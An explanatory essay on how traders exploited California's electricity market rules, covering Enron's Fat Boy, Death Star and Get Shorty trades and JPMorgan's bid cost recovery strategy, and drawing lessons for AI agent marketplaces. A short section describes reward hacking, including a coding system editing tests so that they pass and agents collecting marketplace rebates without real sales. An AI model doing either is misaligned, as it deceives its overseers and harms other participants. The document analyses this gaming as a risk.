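# What electricity market gaming teaches about AI agents exploiting designed market rules

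## How does a designed electricity market work, and what counts as exploiting it?

A wholesale electricity market is an auction in which power plants, and increasingly batteries, sell electricity to the utilities that deliver it to homes and businesses. In much of the United States, a non-profit company runs both the auction and the high-voltage grid, using software that follows a published rulebook. Since California's market opened in 1998, traders there have repeatedly found ways to collect payments under the rules without supplying what the payments were for. Online marketplaces where artificial intelligence (AI) systems buy and sell for people and firms may have similar loopholes, because software applies written rules there too.

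The market operator is the company that runs the auctions and the grid. In California, it is the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). CAISO's rulebook, called the tariff, takes effect only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. FERC, a US regulator, also punishes manipulation of these markets.

### Why electricity needs a designed market

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and keeping them matched is the first task FERC lists for a market operator. For most of the industry's history, there was no stored electricity to draw on. As late as 2017, Kleit's *Market Manipulation in California's Electricity Markets* said that effective storage of electricity did not exist. Storage has since grown quickly, with battery capacity reaching about 25,700 megawatts (MW) by the end of 2025, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025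 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). Batteries move power from noon to evening, but someone still has to balance the grid minute by minute.

A second difficulty is that electricity spreads over every available path between a plant and a city, regardless of the route named in the sales contract, so a deal between two parties can overload a line that neither considered. Private deals cannot resolve this in the time available, so the operator collects bids from everyone and uses software to determine which plants should run.

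The software looks for the pattern of plant output with the lowest total stated cost that meets demand exactly, keeps every line within its limit, and keeps every plant within its technical range. In the simplest case, it accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The last offer accepted sets the price that all the sellers receive. A small seller then has good reason to bid its true cost, because its bid determines whether it runs but has almost no effect on the price it receives. Much of the California history that follows involves payments where sellers lacked this reason to bid their true costs.

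Electricity prices vary by location. According to FERC, the price at each location, called the locational marginal price, has three parts: the cost of producing the next unit of energy, the cost of energy lost along the wires, and congestion, the extra cost that arises when a line is full. Suppose plants in a desert sell power at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the only plant in a town sells at $60, and the line between them can carry 100 MW. The town needs 150 MW, and its buyers pay the town's $60 price for all of it, so one hour of power costs them 150 × $60 = $9,000. The desert plants receive 100 × $20 = $2,000 and the town plant receives 50 × $60 = $3,000. The remaining $4,000 is congestion rent, equal to the $40 price difference times the 100 MW on the line. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring reports that congestion rent was $485 million in 2025.

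The same calculation sets what a trader earns for relieving congestion. A trader who schedules 10 MW from the town to the desert, opposite to the direction most traders want, makes room for another 10 MW toward the town and earns 10 × $40 = $400. This is called a congestion payment, and it goes to a party whose schedule appears to relieve an overloaded line. The payment makes sense as long as the scheduled power will actually flow.

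### One trading day

Bids for the next day's electricity close at 10:00 a.m. Pacific time in the day-ahead market run by CAISO, California's grid operator. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance May Report* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The software loads its inputs and tests whether each area has enough supply of its own. It then checks for sellers who could dictate the price and can lower their bids. Next, it runs the auction. A further run compares the demand the auction served with CAISO's own forecast and arranges extra capacity if the auction served less than forecast. CAISO aims to publish the results by 1:00 p.m. It did so on 19 of 31 days in May 2026, the first month in which the day-ahead market also covered the territory of PacifiCorp, a utility with customers in several western states.

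A day-ahead result is a financial commitment, but actual supply and demand never quite match the plan. Clouds arrive, a power plant shuts down unexpectedly, or people turn on air conditioners. A second auction, the real-time market, runs every few minutes to correct the first, and the operator settles only the differences from the day-ahead result at the real-time price.

Suppose a plant with fuel costs of $35 per MWh sold 100 MWh the day before at $40, for $4,000. In real time the price drops to $25, and the software turns the plant down to 60 MWh. The plant keeps its $4,000 and buys back the other 40 MWh at $25, for $1,000. After paying $2,100 for fuel, it gains $900. At full output it would have gained $500. Buying back is an ordinary and useful part of the design, because cheaper plants supply the power and the seller is better off as well.

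The operator also buys ancillary services, which are reserve and balancing capacity that keep the grid stable. Some plants and batteries let the operator adjust their output up or down automatically, and others stand by in case a large unit fails. These services cost $94.5 million in 2025, a little over one percent of the $8.45 billion cost of serving CAISO's own area. Sellers earn most of this money for promising capacity that the operator may not use that day, so the operator has to check that they can deliver it. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring found that 7 percent of resources failed unannounced performance audits and compliance tests in 2025, down from 22 percent in 2022.

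The market keeps adding products. On May 1, 2026, the day-ahead market gained two more capacity products, imbalance reserves and reliability capacity, which cover differences between the day-ahead plan and what happens on the day. Each new product comes with its own definition of what a seller must do to get paid.

### Why some sellers receive more than the market price

A make-whole payment is a payment outside the auction that covers the gap between a seller's bid costs and its market revenue. California's main form is bid cost recovery. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled a case against a JPMorgan trading subsidiary, gives an example. The software commits a unit bid at $50 per MWh, and the market price is $30. The operator pays the other $20, so the seller receives the full $50 bid.

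The software sometimes chooses a $50 plant in a $30 market because a large gas unit takes hours to start and cannot run steadily below a certain output, its minimum running level. If the grid will need the unit at six in the evening, it may have to start at noon and run at that level while prices are low. The market price reflects the cost of one more megawatt-hour, not the cost of starting a plant and keeping it running. An owner who expected to lose money during those hours would stay out of the market or raise every bid to make up for the loss.

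So the owner states a lump sum for running at the minimum level, and the operator guarantees it. In FERC's second example the sum is $5,000 for 50 MWh, or $100 per MWh. At a market price of $30 the plant earns $1,500 from the auction, and the operator owes the other $3,500, which is $70 per MWh. In its simplest form the rule is

top-up = stated cost − market revenue, whenever that difference is above zero.

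Under the California tariff, a unit's "bid cost" meant the price its owner had submitted, whatever the unit's fuel and operating costs really were. A seller who receives the market price gains little by overstating its costs, because a high bid mainly risks losing the sale. But if the seller expects a top-up, each dollar it adds to its stated cost earns it another dollar, provided the software still picks it. The tariff therefore has to limit the costs that owners may state.

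Bid cost recovery is small compared with the whole market. It came to $151 million in 2025, of which $137 million went to CAISO's own area, where gas plants received 88 percent. A few owners can still earn a large part of their income from it.

Operators can also bypass the software and order a plant to run, usually to support voltage or meet another local need. Energy from these manual orders equaled 0.41 percent of CAISO's load in 2025. The plant typically receives the higher of its bid and the market price.

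### Who runs, watches and regulates the market

FERC requires every regional operator to have an independent market monitor, as CAISO notes. California's Department of Market Monitoring is part of CAISO, the operator it monitors, but the tariff provisions in CAISO (2017) give it some independence. The department answers to the governing board on its core work. Management may comment on its drafts but may not alter its reports or dictate conclusions. The department has access to the operator's market data and can report the operator to FERC.

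The monitor has limited power to act on what it sees. When it has credible evidence that a participant has broken the rules, it must refer the matter to FERC in confidence and stop acting on it, although it may keep watching for repeats. It also recommends rule changes, which the operator may decline, but the operator must tell FERC when the two disagree. If the monitor thinks that publicising a flaw could lead traders to exploit it, it must warn only the operator, the board and FERC's staff.

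CAISO (2010) said the department's economists reviewed market design and performance day to day, with the Market Surveillance Committee in a complementary role. *Market Oversight and Data Access*, a draft chapter on oversight of the western market, describes the committee as a source of independent outside expertise and recommendations for CAISO's leadership. Neither body can change a rule. CAISO drafts rule changes, and FERC accepts or rejects them.

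### Arbitrage, market power, exploits and fraud

Four kinds of conduct can produce surprising profits in such a market, and people in the industry often call all of them gaming.

Arbitrage means buying something where or when it is cheap and selling it where or when it is expensive. A battery does this when it charges at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and discharges in the evening. A financial trader can do it without owning a plant by placing a virtual bid, which sells energy in the day-ahead market and buys the same amount back in real time. If day-ahead prices are too high, these sales push them down toward the real-time level. The market's designers want virtual bidders to take part, and these bidders made about $58.6 million in 2025 after charges.

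Market power is the ability to move the price by withholding supply or raising one's bid. Suppose a firm owns two 100 MW plants, each costing $30 per MWh to run, in a market where the price is $40. Together they earn $2,000 an hour after running costs. If the firm shuts one and the price rises to $90, the other earns $6,000 an hour alone. This can happen even when the rules have no flaw. Kleit, drawing on earlier work by the economist Severin Borenstein and colleagues, explains that electricity is so prone to this because customers on fixed retail prices do not cut back when the wholesale price rises, and because only a few plants have spare capacity when demand is high. He also cited the lack of storage, and the market monitor credits new batteries with helping to reduce the number of potentially uncompetitive hours in 2025.

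An exploit is behavior that the rules reward even though it defeats the purpose of the reward. Kleit gives an example from the 1970s, when federal rules fixed the price of natural gas from "old" wells but let gas from "new" wells sell at the market price. The higher price was meant to increase the supply of gas. Many owners instead shut their old wells and drilled new ones right beside them. The gas qualified as new, but the old wells could have produced it just as well.

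Fraud requires a falsehood that somebody relies on. Enron, the Houston energy company, reported large profits that depended on what Kleit calls "tortured accounting", and it collapsed once outsiders examined its accounts closely. The owners of the gas wells, by contrast, did not need to lie to anyone.

Clear cases of gaming are little help in judging borderline ones. CAISO's *ISO Market Monitoring & Information Protocol* (2000), whose terms applied from January 1998, defines gaming as "taking unfair advantage of the rules and procedures" in a way that harms efficiency and consumers. It lists market power, design flaws and anomalous behaviour under separate headings. But it gives no test for "unfair", so a trader who has followed every written rule can reasonably ask what else fairness requires.

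Kleit argues that much of what FERC condemned in Enron's California trading was arbitrage and hedging in response to large utilities that were holding down the prices they paid. He discloses that he worked as a paid expert for Enron in Louisiana in the 1990s, but his argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

A quieter dispute concerns congestion revenue rights, contracts that pay the holder the congestion part of the price difference between two places. CAISO auctions them, and in 2025 the buyers collected about $48 million more than they had paid. Electricity customers who fund the transmission system bore the loss. The buyers see this as successful trading, but the market monitor sees the auction itself as the defect. A 2019 reform reduced the losses without ending them, and the monitor has kept recommending further changes since. The trade publication RTO Insider reported that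 when CAISO first took up the question, financial traders made clear that they would fight to keep the auctions.

There is also no sharp line between exploits and fraud. In the JPMorgan case, FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the firm's bids "falsely appeared economic" to the market software. The firm neither admitted nor denied the violations. A bid is an offer, and it is hard to say whether an offer can be false. The legal offence of manipulation requires deceptive conduct and a particular state of mind, so an exploit is not necessarily manipulation.

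Market power and exploits can also occur together. If the operator needs a particular plant to support local voltage, that plant has market power and can ask a high price because no other plant can replace it. It collects that price because the market's designers chose to pay manually ordered plants the higher of their bid and the market price.

A workable test is whether the buyer got what the payment was meant to buy. The battery delivers evening power, while the second gas well delivers nothing extra. But applying the test requires knowing the payment's purpose, and a tariff seldom states that in a form that software can check.

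### AI agents as market participants

An AI agent is an AI system that acts, such as by bidding or signing contracts, with little or no human approval of each step. In an agent marketplace, agents act for both buyers and sellers under rules that a platform sets. The platform's position is close to CAISO's because it decides what counts as a sale, who ranks first, and which behaviour earns a rebate or refund.

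In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well on the measure a system is trained or told to maximise while missing the measure's purpose. For example, a coding system that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. Reward hacking is very similar to an exploit, but a different party can lose. The coding system fails its own user, while an agent that collects a marketplace's rebates without making real sales may serve its owner perfectly at the expense of the platform and everyone else on it. That owner has little reason to complain or to check what the agent is doing.

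Electricity markets and agent marketplaces have a similar structure. Both have public rules, which software applies literally to every bid regardless of why it was submitted, and participants who search for the most profitable strategy under those rules. In California, trading desks did the searching, which required people who could read a tariff closely. Agents could search faster and try many more variations. The comparison may be weaker for oversight, since CAISO has meters on the plants, a monitor with access to its data and the backing of a federal regulator, and a new marketplace might open with none of these.

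## What did Enron and other traders do in California in 2000 and 2001?

Wholesale electricity in California cost about $32 per MWh in April 2000, including reserves. By December, the average was about $265, according to CAISO figures that Kleit reproduces, and prices stayed high until the summer of 2001. The large utilities ran out of money, and some customers lost power in rolling blackouts. In May 2002, after Enron's collapse, its lawyers gave FERC internal memos describing trades with names such as Fat Boy and Death Star. Most of these trades used gaps in a market design that was only two years old when the crisis began.

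### The 1998 design

Two organizations ran the market that opened in April 1998. The California Power Exchange auctioned energy for the next day, while CAISO managed congestion, bought reserves and balanced the grid in real time. The state required its three big utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, to sell all their plants' output and buy all their power through the exchange. They had almost no long-term contracts to protect them from a price rise. The state also controlled retail prices.

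According to the FERC staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), the exchange held its auctions at 7 a.m. By 10 a.m., the exchange and other certified firms, called scheduling coordinators, sent CAISO their schedules for the next day, listing the plants that would run and the demand they would serve. Each coordinator's supply had to equal its demand. If the schedules overloaded a line, CAISO charged the coordinators that had scheduled power in the crowded direction and paid those that had scheduled it the other way.

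CAISO calculated these charges and payments with a simplified model of the grid. The model used a few large price zones instead of a price at each location, and it assumed power followed the route written in the schedule. CAISO also had little information about what happened outside its territory. Most importantly, it made congestion payments for schedules filed before delivery and did not take the money back if the power never flowed.

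Price caps added another weakness. CAISO would pay no more than $750 per MWh in its real-time market until July 2000, then $500, then $250 from August 7, while neighboring states had no cap. Inside California, the cap also limited what a utility would pay in the exchange, because the utility could wait and buy in real time instead.

PG&E's bids for August 26, 2000 show the effect. It expected to need 9,060 MW between noon and 1 p.m., and offered to buy all of it at $75 or less but only half at $200. The exchange price was $249.39, so PG&E bought 3,813 MW and left more than 5,200 MW for the real-time market. Buying less in the exchange lowered the price of everything PG&E did buy there. But CAISO, which had designed the real-time market for less than 5 percent of demand, had to find more than half of PG&E's supply at the last minute.

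### Fat Boy: invented demand

This under-buying often pushed the real-time price above the exchange price, so other traders wanted to sell at the real-time price. A plant inside California could do so by producing more than it had scheduled, but an importer had to schedule its power in advance, and the schedule had to balance.

Enron balanced its schedule by including demand that didn't exist. Suppose it had 1,000 MW of supply and customers who needed 500 MW. It would schedule 1,000 MW of demand, its customers would use 500 MW, and CAISO, the grid operator, would pay Enron the real-time price for the other 500 MW. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) found that Enron routinely overstated its demand by 500 to 1,000 MW during 2000.

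The trade could backfire. On May 20 and 21, 2000, unexpectedly high demand drove the real-time price to the $750 cap while the exchange price stayed between $40 and $50. Enron and Powerex, a Canadian power trader, scheduled between 1,000 and 2,000 MW of excess supply for May 22 and did well. They repeated the trade on May 23, but the real-time price dropped to around $200 and the exchange price rose to between $300 and $500, so they would have earned more by selling through the exchange.

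These schedules were false, and CAISO knew about them. Reliant, a generating company, told FERC that CAISO had created an artificial demand point to help the company submit a balanced schedule. The electricity was real, and it reduced the shortage that CAISO had to fill. FERC's staff still classed Fat Boy as gaming because it relied on false information. They also concluded that Fat Boy did not set the real-time price and that the utilities' under-buying was a far greater concern for CAISO.

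### Congestion payments for power that never flowed

Other trades collected congestion payments without moving any electricity. In an early case, known as the Silver Peak incident, Enron used the exchange on May 25, 1999 to schedule 2,900 MW across a line between Southern California and Nevada that had only 15 MW of capacity available. This triggered CAISO's congestion procedures. The exchange investigated, and Enron agreed to a cash settlement.

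The schedule makes more sense as Enron's test of how the software handled an impossible request than as an ordinary sale, because nobody could have delivered nearly 200 times what the line could carry. FERC's staff describe it as the first instance of the congestion trades in the memos. These trades continued after the settlement, and later versions were more complex and involved other companies.

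The simplest version used non-firm exports, which are sales that the seller may interrupt. A trader scheduled an export over a line crowded with imports, collected the congestion payment, and cancelled the export after the last scheduling deadline. CAISO found that Enron earned $54,000 this way on three days between June 14 and July 20, 2000. CAISO banned the practice on July 21 and found no later cases. Traders could still do much the same with firm exports or with power passing through the state.

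Death Star, which CAISO called a circular schedule, required no cancellation. Suppose the lines from Southern to Northern California are full and the congestion price is $40 per MWh. A trader schedules 100 MW in the opposite direction, entering California from Oregon and leaving for Arizona. The software counts this as 100 MW of relief, so CAISO pays the trader 100 × $40 = $4,000 for the hour. The trader also schedules 100 MW from Arizona back to Oregon over lines that CAISO does not control. If using those lines costs $6 per MWh, the trader pays $600 and keeps $3,400. The two schedules form a loop, so no plant has to produce the power and the crowded lines get no relief.

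CAISO thought that circular schedules might sometimes relieve congestion, because they reserved space on lines outside California that other traders' power could in effect use. But electricity often did not follow the scheduled route, so the relief might exist only in the model. Circular schedules also made the grid harder to run in an emergency. If operators cut the import half of a schedule because one line had failed, they also removed the source of the export half, which was supposed to be relieving another line.

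Wheel-Out exploited a flaw in how the software handled lines that were out of service. The program could not reject schedules on these lines, so CAISO set their capacity to almost zero, and the program would try to make the schedules in the two directions offset each other. If one trader had scheduled 50 MW into California, another could earn a congestion payment by scheduling 50 MW out. Operators cancelled both schedules shortly before delivery, but the second trader kept the payment. CAISO published notices of line outages, so traders could find these opportunities in advance. In 1999, CAISO had proposed changing the software to reject such schedules, but the Power Exchange opposed the change because it would have conflicted with the exchange's own software.

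### Load Shift: raising the price of congestion

Enron also tried to make congestion more expensive. It had paid $3.6 million for rights to 1,000 MW of north-to-south capacity on Path 26, one of the two main links between Northern and Southern California. This gave it 62 percent of all such rights on the path. The rights paid their owner the congestion price for each megawatt, much like the congestion revenue rights CAISO auctions today.

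In a Load Shift, Enron overstated its demand in the south and understated it in the north by the same amount. Its total schedule still balanced, but a shift of 100 MW made it appear that another 100 MW had to travel south. If this raised the congestion price by $5, Enron's rights would earn an extra 1,000 × $5 = $5,000 an hour.

Enron's rights on Path 26 earned about $34 million between February 2000 and March 2001, but little of this came from Load Shift. CAISO found that 98 percent of the money came from hours when the path would have been congested even without Enron's schedules. Only 21 hours, worth about $181,000 or 0.5 percent of the total, matched the method in the memos. CAISO also estimated that Enron could have gained between $1.4 million and $3.2 million by inventing demand in the south and so raising the price when the path was already full. That estimate is probably too high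 for Enron's own gain on Path 26, but it leaves out the higher charges that other traders may have paid and any effect on other lines.

Much of the congestion came from PG&E's under-buying. When PG&E understated demand in the north, northern power appeared to be available for the south, and the scheduled flow on Path 26 increased. Enron profited because it owned the rights, but it also tried to manipulate the price. Jeffrey Richter, who managed its short-term California trading desk, admitted in a 2003 plea agreement that he and others had misstated the location of demand to create the appearance of congestion.

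### Get Shorty: selling reserves and buying them back

CAISO bought ancillary services, such as reserves, a day ahead and again an hour ahead. The tariff allowed a seller to buy back its reserves in the later auction. A trader who sold 100 MW at $30 per MW and bought it back at $10 made $2,000 for each hour. This was permissible arbitrage if the trader actually had the reserves it sold.

Enron sometimes sold reserves it did not have. Sellers had to identify the generating unit that would provide the reserves, so traders without one submitted false information. They expected to buy the obligation back before anyone needed the capacity. If nobody else had offered reserves in the hour-ahead market, CAISO would have lacked capacity it was counting on.

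FERC also describes a CAISO employee's improvised attempt to stop the buy-backs. The employee phoned an Enron trader and suggested a bid of $91.86, which would set the hour-ahead price at its ceiling and make buying back unprofitable. The trader then bid the maximum price. The incident appears to have been isolated.

### Ricochet: leaving the state to escape the cap

The price cap applied to bids in CAISO's real-time market. If those bids did not cover demand, CAISO bought power directly from other suppliers and would pay more than the cap to avoid a blackout. A trader could buy power in the exchange, export it to a partner for a fee, and have it sold back to CAISO as an import. Kleit compares this relabeling to what the gas producers did when they drilled "new" wells beside their old ones.

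The trade became a clear way around the cap only in late 2000. During the summer and early fall, CAISO very rarely paid more than the cap for these direct purchases. Then gas prices soared, and suppliers offered less power in the regular real-time market. By the first week of December, CAISO was getting most of its real-time energy through direct purchases of imports, and it found strong evidence that suppliers were evading the $250 cap.

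FERC's staff named ten sellers that may have made close to $10 million from Ricochet in that week alone. The CAISO data behind this figure covered only cases in which the same company exported and imported power, so they left out trades made through a partner, the method described in the Enron memos. Matching a company's exports with its imports also does not prove that the same power left and came back.

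Buying power a day ahead in the hope of selling it at a higher real-time price is ordinary arbitrage, and the buyer risks a fall in the price. FERC's staff objected to suppliers who held power back until CAISO had to accept their price, which the staff considered an exercise of market power.

### What the trades earned, and for whom

CAISO searched its records for trades that resembled those in the memos, regardless of which company made them. The table gives CAISO's estimates for four patterns. "Relief schedules" are schedules that earned payments for appearing to reduce congestion.

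| Pattern | Period | All companies | Enron | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible circular schedules (Death Star) | 1998–2002 | $14.4 million | $2.8 million | Coral Power, $3.9 million |
| Relief schedules cut before delivery, excluding known cuts by CAISO | January 2000–June 2002 | $2.8 million | $0.1 million | San Diego Gas & Electric, $0.7 million |
| Relief schedules on closed lines (Wheel-Out) | April 1998–June 2002 | $6.6 million | $0.3 million | Electric Clearinghouse, $2.1 million |
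| Reserve buy-backs (Get Shorty), after losses | 1999–May 2002 | $59.6 million | $5.1 million | Coral Power, $17.1 million |

Enron received about a tenth of the total. Sempra, Avista and a public utility, the Modesto Irrigation District, each earned more than $10 million from reserve buy-backs, at least about twice as much as Enron.

These figures are based on suspicious patterns, and some of the trades were probably legitimate. The largest figure is the hardest to interpret, because CAISO could not tell whether a company had any reserves when it sold them, and could check delivery only when it called on them. In June 2000, Enron failed to deliver 28 percent of the energy CAISO requested from its reserves, compared with 4 percent for the whole year. This check could not detect sales of nonexistent reserves if Enron bought them back before CAISO called on them.

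To find circular schedules, CAISO looked for imports and exports of about the same size by the same company. This test would include a genuine delivery from Oregon to Arizona but miss a loop split between two companies. Only $484,000 of Enron's $2.8 million came from the routes between the Northwest and the Southwest described in the memos.

The evidence on intent is also limited for the other two patterns. About half of the closed-line payments came from one five-hour outage at the Four Corners connection on May 28, 2000. A trader might have submitted a schedule before learning that a line would close. CAISO could classify only about 10 percent of these payments for 2000 to 2002 as avoidable, and it lacked the records to judge almost all the rest. Operators recorded no reason for $1.6 million of the cut schedules.

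Enron controlled less than a tenth of California's generating capacity, so it relied on other companies' plants and transmission lines. FERC obtained an Enron handbook that listed which partners to call when prices were high or low. Enron usually took half the profit on energy and a quarter on reserves. Its partners included municipal utilities, some of which controlled lines that CAISO could not monitor.

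Enron also tried to keep its methods from competitors. In March 2001, an employee told colleagues about a new route and instructed them to put an intermediary between Enron and other traders. He was sure that Powerex would copy the trade if it saw the route, and wrote that "we do not want competition."

### How much of the crisis did the exploits cause?

The four patterns in the table brought in about $83 million over more than four years. A rough calculation shows that this was small compared with the cost of higher electricity prices. Suppose PG&E's 9,060 MW on August 26 had cost $250 per MWh instead of the roughly $75 that FERC's staff thought gas prices could justify. The extra cost for that hour would be $1.6 million, before counting what PG&E earned from its own plants. At that rate, one utility's extra costs would reach $83 million in 53 hours.

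A trader's earnings do not measure the damage, because a small trade can raise the price for everyone. Still, the timing suggests that Fat Boy was not a major cause of high prices. Enron's overstatement of demand fell sharply in late November and early December 2000, as prices approached their peak. Enron overstated demand again from August to November 2001, when average prices were below $70.

FERC's staff also found no evidence that the trades in the memos contributed to the blackouts. Robert McCullough had argued before a California Senate committee that they did. CAISO replied that fictitious demand could not hide power from its operators, because they declared emergencies based on actual supply and demand. Congestion trades changed payments but generally did not affect the physical flow of power.

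FERC's staff traced the crisis mainly to a shortage of supply and a badly designed market. They also found significant manipulation, but thought it would not have succeeded in a properly working market. The Pacific Northwest had less hydropower to sell, so California burned more gas. Between May and October 2000, its power plants used 44 percent more gas than in the same months of 1999. Gas also became much more expensive. In Kleit's model of the California market, a fourfold rise in gas prices could lift the electricity price from $50 to $140, even with perfect competition. The model does not include the loss of hydropower or the shortage of pollution permits.

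Exports made the shortage worse, but traders may not have been exporting only to get higher prices elsewhere. From May to October 2000, exports were about 200 percent higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999. Yet CAISO found that prices at nearby trading hubs rarely exceeded its own and fell when it lowered its price cap. This suggests that California's prices were driving those of its neighbors. Some generators may have exported because they wanted long-term contracts, which California's utilities could not offer.

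Manipulation of the gas market may have done more damage than Enron's electricity trades. Traders gave false prices to the publications that compiled gas price indices. Reliant bought and sold gas in rapid bursts at Topock, a trading point on the California border. FERC's staff estimated that Reliant's trading raised the price there by an average of $1.69 per million British thermal units (Btu) over nine months. A typical California gas plant burned about 10 million Btu to produce one MWh, so this would add about $17 to the cost of each MWh. The staff accepted that genuine scarcity explained part of the gas price, but they could not separate its effect from that of manipulation.

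The bids of several large generators are also strong evidence of market power. In May 2000, fuel for an inefficient gas plant cost about $56 per MWh, while some generators were bidding close to the $750 cap. By September, the fuel cost had risen to about $90, but the same companies were bidding $250 or less because CAISO had lowered the cap. The generators argued that high bids reflected scarcity, the risk of breakdowns, and limits on how many hours their plants could run. FERC's staff replied that costs and scarcity had increased over the summer, so these reasons could not explain why the bids fell. The staff accepted that a bid of $250 might include a reasonable premium for scarcity. Duke, which had already sold much of its output under longer contracts and so had less to gain from a high spot price, bid closer to its costs that summer.

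Economists still disagree about how much of the price increase came from market power. Kleit describes the research as mixed, citing studies by Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, by Joskow and Kahn, and by Harvey and Hogan. The answer depends largely on why so many plants were out of service. Their owners may have withheld them to raise prices, or the plants may have needed repairs after running unusually hard. Both explanations can be true, since a shortage gives the owner of each remaining plant more power over the price.

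In *FERC Response to West Coast Energy Crisis Is Late, Weak*, Slocum (2003), research director of the energy program at the consumer group Public Citizen, blamed the crisis on willful manipulation by energy companies. He said FERC had finally reached the same conclusion. But FERC's staff still regarded the shortage and the market design as the root causes.

Kleit argues almost the opposite, that the utilities were the most obvious manipulators and that the traders' response reduced the damage. His argument is persuasive for Fat Boy, which supplied real power when it was badly needed. FERC's staff agreed that the utilities had submitted false schedules and broken the tariff, although they saw no profits to recover from a strategy meant to reduce costs. But Kleit's defense of the traders does not work for Wheel-Out payments to traders who knew the line was closed, or for the sale of reserves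 that did not exist, because those trades supplied nothing that could ease the shortage.

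## How did JPMorgan profit from a cost guarantee between 2010 and 2012?

On April 1, 2009, CAISO replaced its 1998 design with one that used locational prices and guaranteed plants' stated costs through bid cost recovery. Between September 2010 and November 2012, a JPMorgan Chase trading subsidiary used this guarantee and similar payments to make money from old gas plants that could not compete on price. FERC's staff counted 12 bidding strategies, nine of them in California. In the 2013 settlement, JPMorgan accepted the facts about its bids and payments.

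### Old plants and high rent

When JPMorgan took over the investment bank Bear Stearns in the spring of 2008, it acquired contracts to run a group of gas plants in Southern California. The contracts covered about 4,000 MW and ran until May 2018. JPMorgan bought the fuel, sold the power and paid the plants' owner, AES, about $170 million a year in rent. The plants were steam boilers from the 1950s and 1960s, which burned more gas per MWh than modern plants. Day-ahead prices averaged $30 to $35 per MWh, which was often less than the plants cost to run.

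The utility Southern California Edison rented all these plants from JPMorgan until the end of 2010, when four units would return to the bank. Six more would follow a year later. To learn the market before the first units returned, JPMorgan rented two others, Huntington Beach 3 and 4, from January 2010. These cost about $45 per MWh to run at their minimum level. For eight months, JPMorgan tried various ways of bidding them, but CAISO seldom selected them and they lost money. On September 8, the bank began using what FERC calls Strategy A.

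### Making an expensive plant look cheap

Once a month, each owner set the lump sum for running at the minimum level. Each owner also gave CAISO a price for every MWh above that level, and this price could change from hour to hour.

Huntington Beach 3 had a minimum level of 91 MW and could produce about 225 MW. The tariff let owners state up to twice their estimated cost of running at the minimum level, and JPMorgan stated the maximum, $8,199 an hour, or about $90 per MWh. For power above 91 MW, it bid −$30 per MWh, the lowest price allowed, which in effect offered to pay CAISO to take the extra power.

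The software evaluated the bids together. At full output, the stated cost was $8,199 for the first 91 MWh, minus $30 for each of the remaining 134 MWh, or $4,020. The total was therefore $4,179 for 225 MWh, less than $19 per MWh, so the software scheduled the plant at full output when the market price was above $30. A bid at the plant's real cost of $45 would usually have failed. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) describes a similar set of bids that made a 400 MW plant appear to cost $2.50 per MWh.

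JPMorgan did not have to pay CAISO the $30, because every seller receives the market price. But if it produced the extra power, it would be selling that power for less than its fuel and other running costs.

So JPMorgan bought the extra power back in the real-time market, usually bidding about 120 percent of the day-ahead price. Whenever the real-time price was below this bid, the software cut the plant to 91 MW, and JPMorgan paid the real-time price for the 134 MWh it no longer had to produce.

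### How the formula left out the revenue

Bid cost recovery was supposed to pay a plant's stated cost minus its market revenue, but JPMorgan received close to its full stated cost of about $90 per MWh for its minimum output and kept the market revenue too. If the revenue had been subtracted, JPMorgan would have received about $90 per MWh in total, which was already twice its actual cost. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn's summary of the case describes the payment as if the revenue had been subtracted.

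The extra money came from a formula that CAISO used to measure how much of its day-ahead schedule a plant had delivered. In its simplest form, the formula was

share delivered = (actual output − minimum level) ÷ (day-ahead schedule − minimum level).

The share was one for a plant that ran at its full schedule and zero for a plant that ran at its minimum level. CAISO multiplied the bid costs above the minimum by this share because FERC had ordered it in 2006 not to guarantee the cost of energy that a plant didn't deliver. But CAISO also multiplied the plant's day-ahead revenue by the share, including revenue for the first 91 MWh, which the plant had delivered.

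When the share was zero, the calculation therefore included no day-ahead revenue. It still included the full $8,199, because a plant earned its minimum-level payment just by running at that level. The zero share also removed the −$30 bids, which would otherwise have reduced the stated cost.

Suppose both the day-ahead and real-time prices were $33. JPMorgan sold 225 MWh for $7,425 and bought back 134 MWh for $4,422, leaving $3,003. Bid cost recovery added $8,199, less a deduction of $884 explained below. JPMorgan therefore received $10,318 for an hour that cost it about $4,100. If CAISO had counted the day-ahead revenue, the top-up for that hour would have been zero and JPMorgan would have lost about $1,100.

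The $884 was the difference between JPMorgan's buy-back bid of $39.60 and the $33 price, multiplied by 134 MWh. CAISO deducted it because JPMorgan had bought the power for less than it had offered to pay. This deduction explains why the traders did not bid the maximum to guarantee the buy-back. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011) gives an example in which a plant buys back 100 MWh at a market price of $50. A bid of $1,000 reduces the plant's top-up by $95,000, while a bid of $60 reduces it by $1,000.

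A low buy-back bid was risky because the plant had to run at full output if the real-time price rose above $39.60. Assuming every MWh cost $45, JPMorgan would then spend $10,125 to earn $7,425 and get no top-up for the hour. CAISO also counted the bids as a surplus, and because it added up the whole day, that surplus reduced the top-ups for other hours.

CAISO created the flaw while trying to prevent another. In simulations before the market opened, it found that some plants could gain by ignoring real-time instructions, so it applied the share to both costs and revenues. Its witness told FERC that extending this to all day-ahead revenue had been a mistake. The formula was in a published settlement manual but, as CAISO (2011) acknowledged, not in the tariff. The flaw did little damage for more than a year because few plants sold a large amount of power in the day-ahead market and then dropped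 to their minimum output.

### The accounts for September 22, 2010

FERC gives the following figures for Huntington Beach 4 on one day, two weeks after Strategy A began.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Real-time buy-backs | −$71,968 |
| **Market revenue** | **$71,962** |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| **Loss at market prices** | **−$34,605** |
| Bid cost recovery | $159,987 |
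| **Profit before rent** | **$125,382** |

Under Strategy A, the plant generated electricity that day and CAISO delivered it to customers, whereas Death Star moved no power. But CAISO paid several times the market price for electricity that cheaper plants could have supplied.

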